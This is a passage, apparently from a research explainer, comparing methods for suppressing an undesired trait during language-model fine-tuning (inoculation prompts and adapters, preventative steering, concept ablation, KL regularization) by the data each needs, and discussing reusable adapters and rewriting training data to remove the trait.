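| Stratified inoculation | The same, plus 50 to 250 clean examples that show the desired trait |
| Inoculation adapter | Usually about 5,000 examples of the undesired trait alone, and a second training run |
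| Preventative steering | Prompts that bring out the trait, and a judge to score the answers |
| Concept ablation | Activations from a model with the trait, and a person or model to interpret them |
| KL regularization | About 1,000 neutral examples, with no labels for either trait |

The examples used to train an inoculation adapter don't have to resemble the task. Adapters trained on unrelated conversations suppressed the undesired trait about as well as ones trained on the task's own questions, so a developer could reuse one adapter for several datasets.

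Developers can also rewrite the training data. Dymkiewicz and colleagues made most of their clean answers by having a language model edit the undesired trait out of mixed ones, then checked the results with other models. A developer who can do this reliably for the whole dataset does not need an inoculation prompt. Rewriting is difficult when no one can yet recognise the flaw well enough to remove it, and the developer may then also struggle to find 250 examples that are certainly clean.
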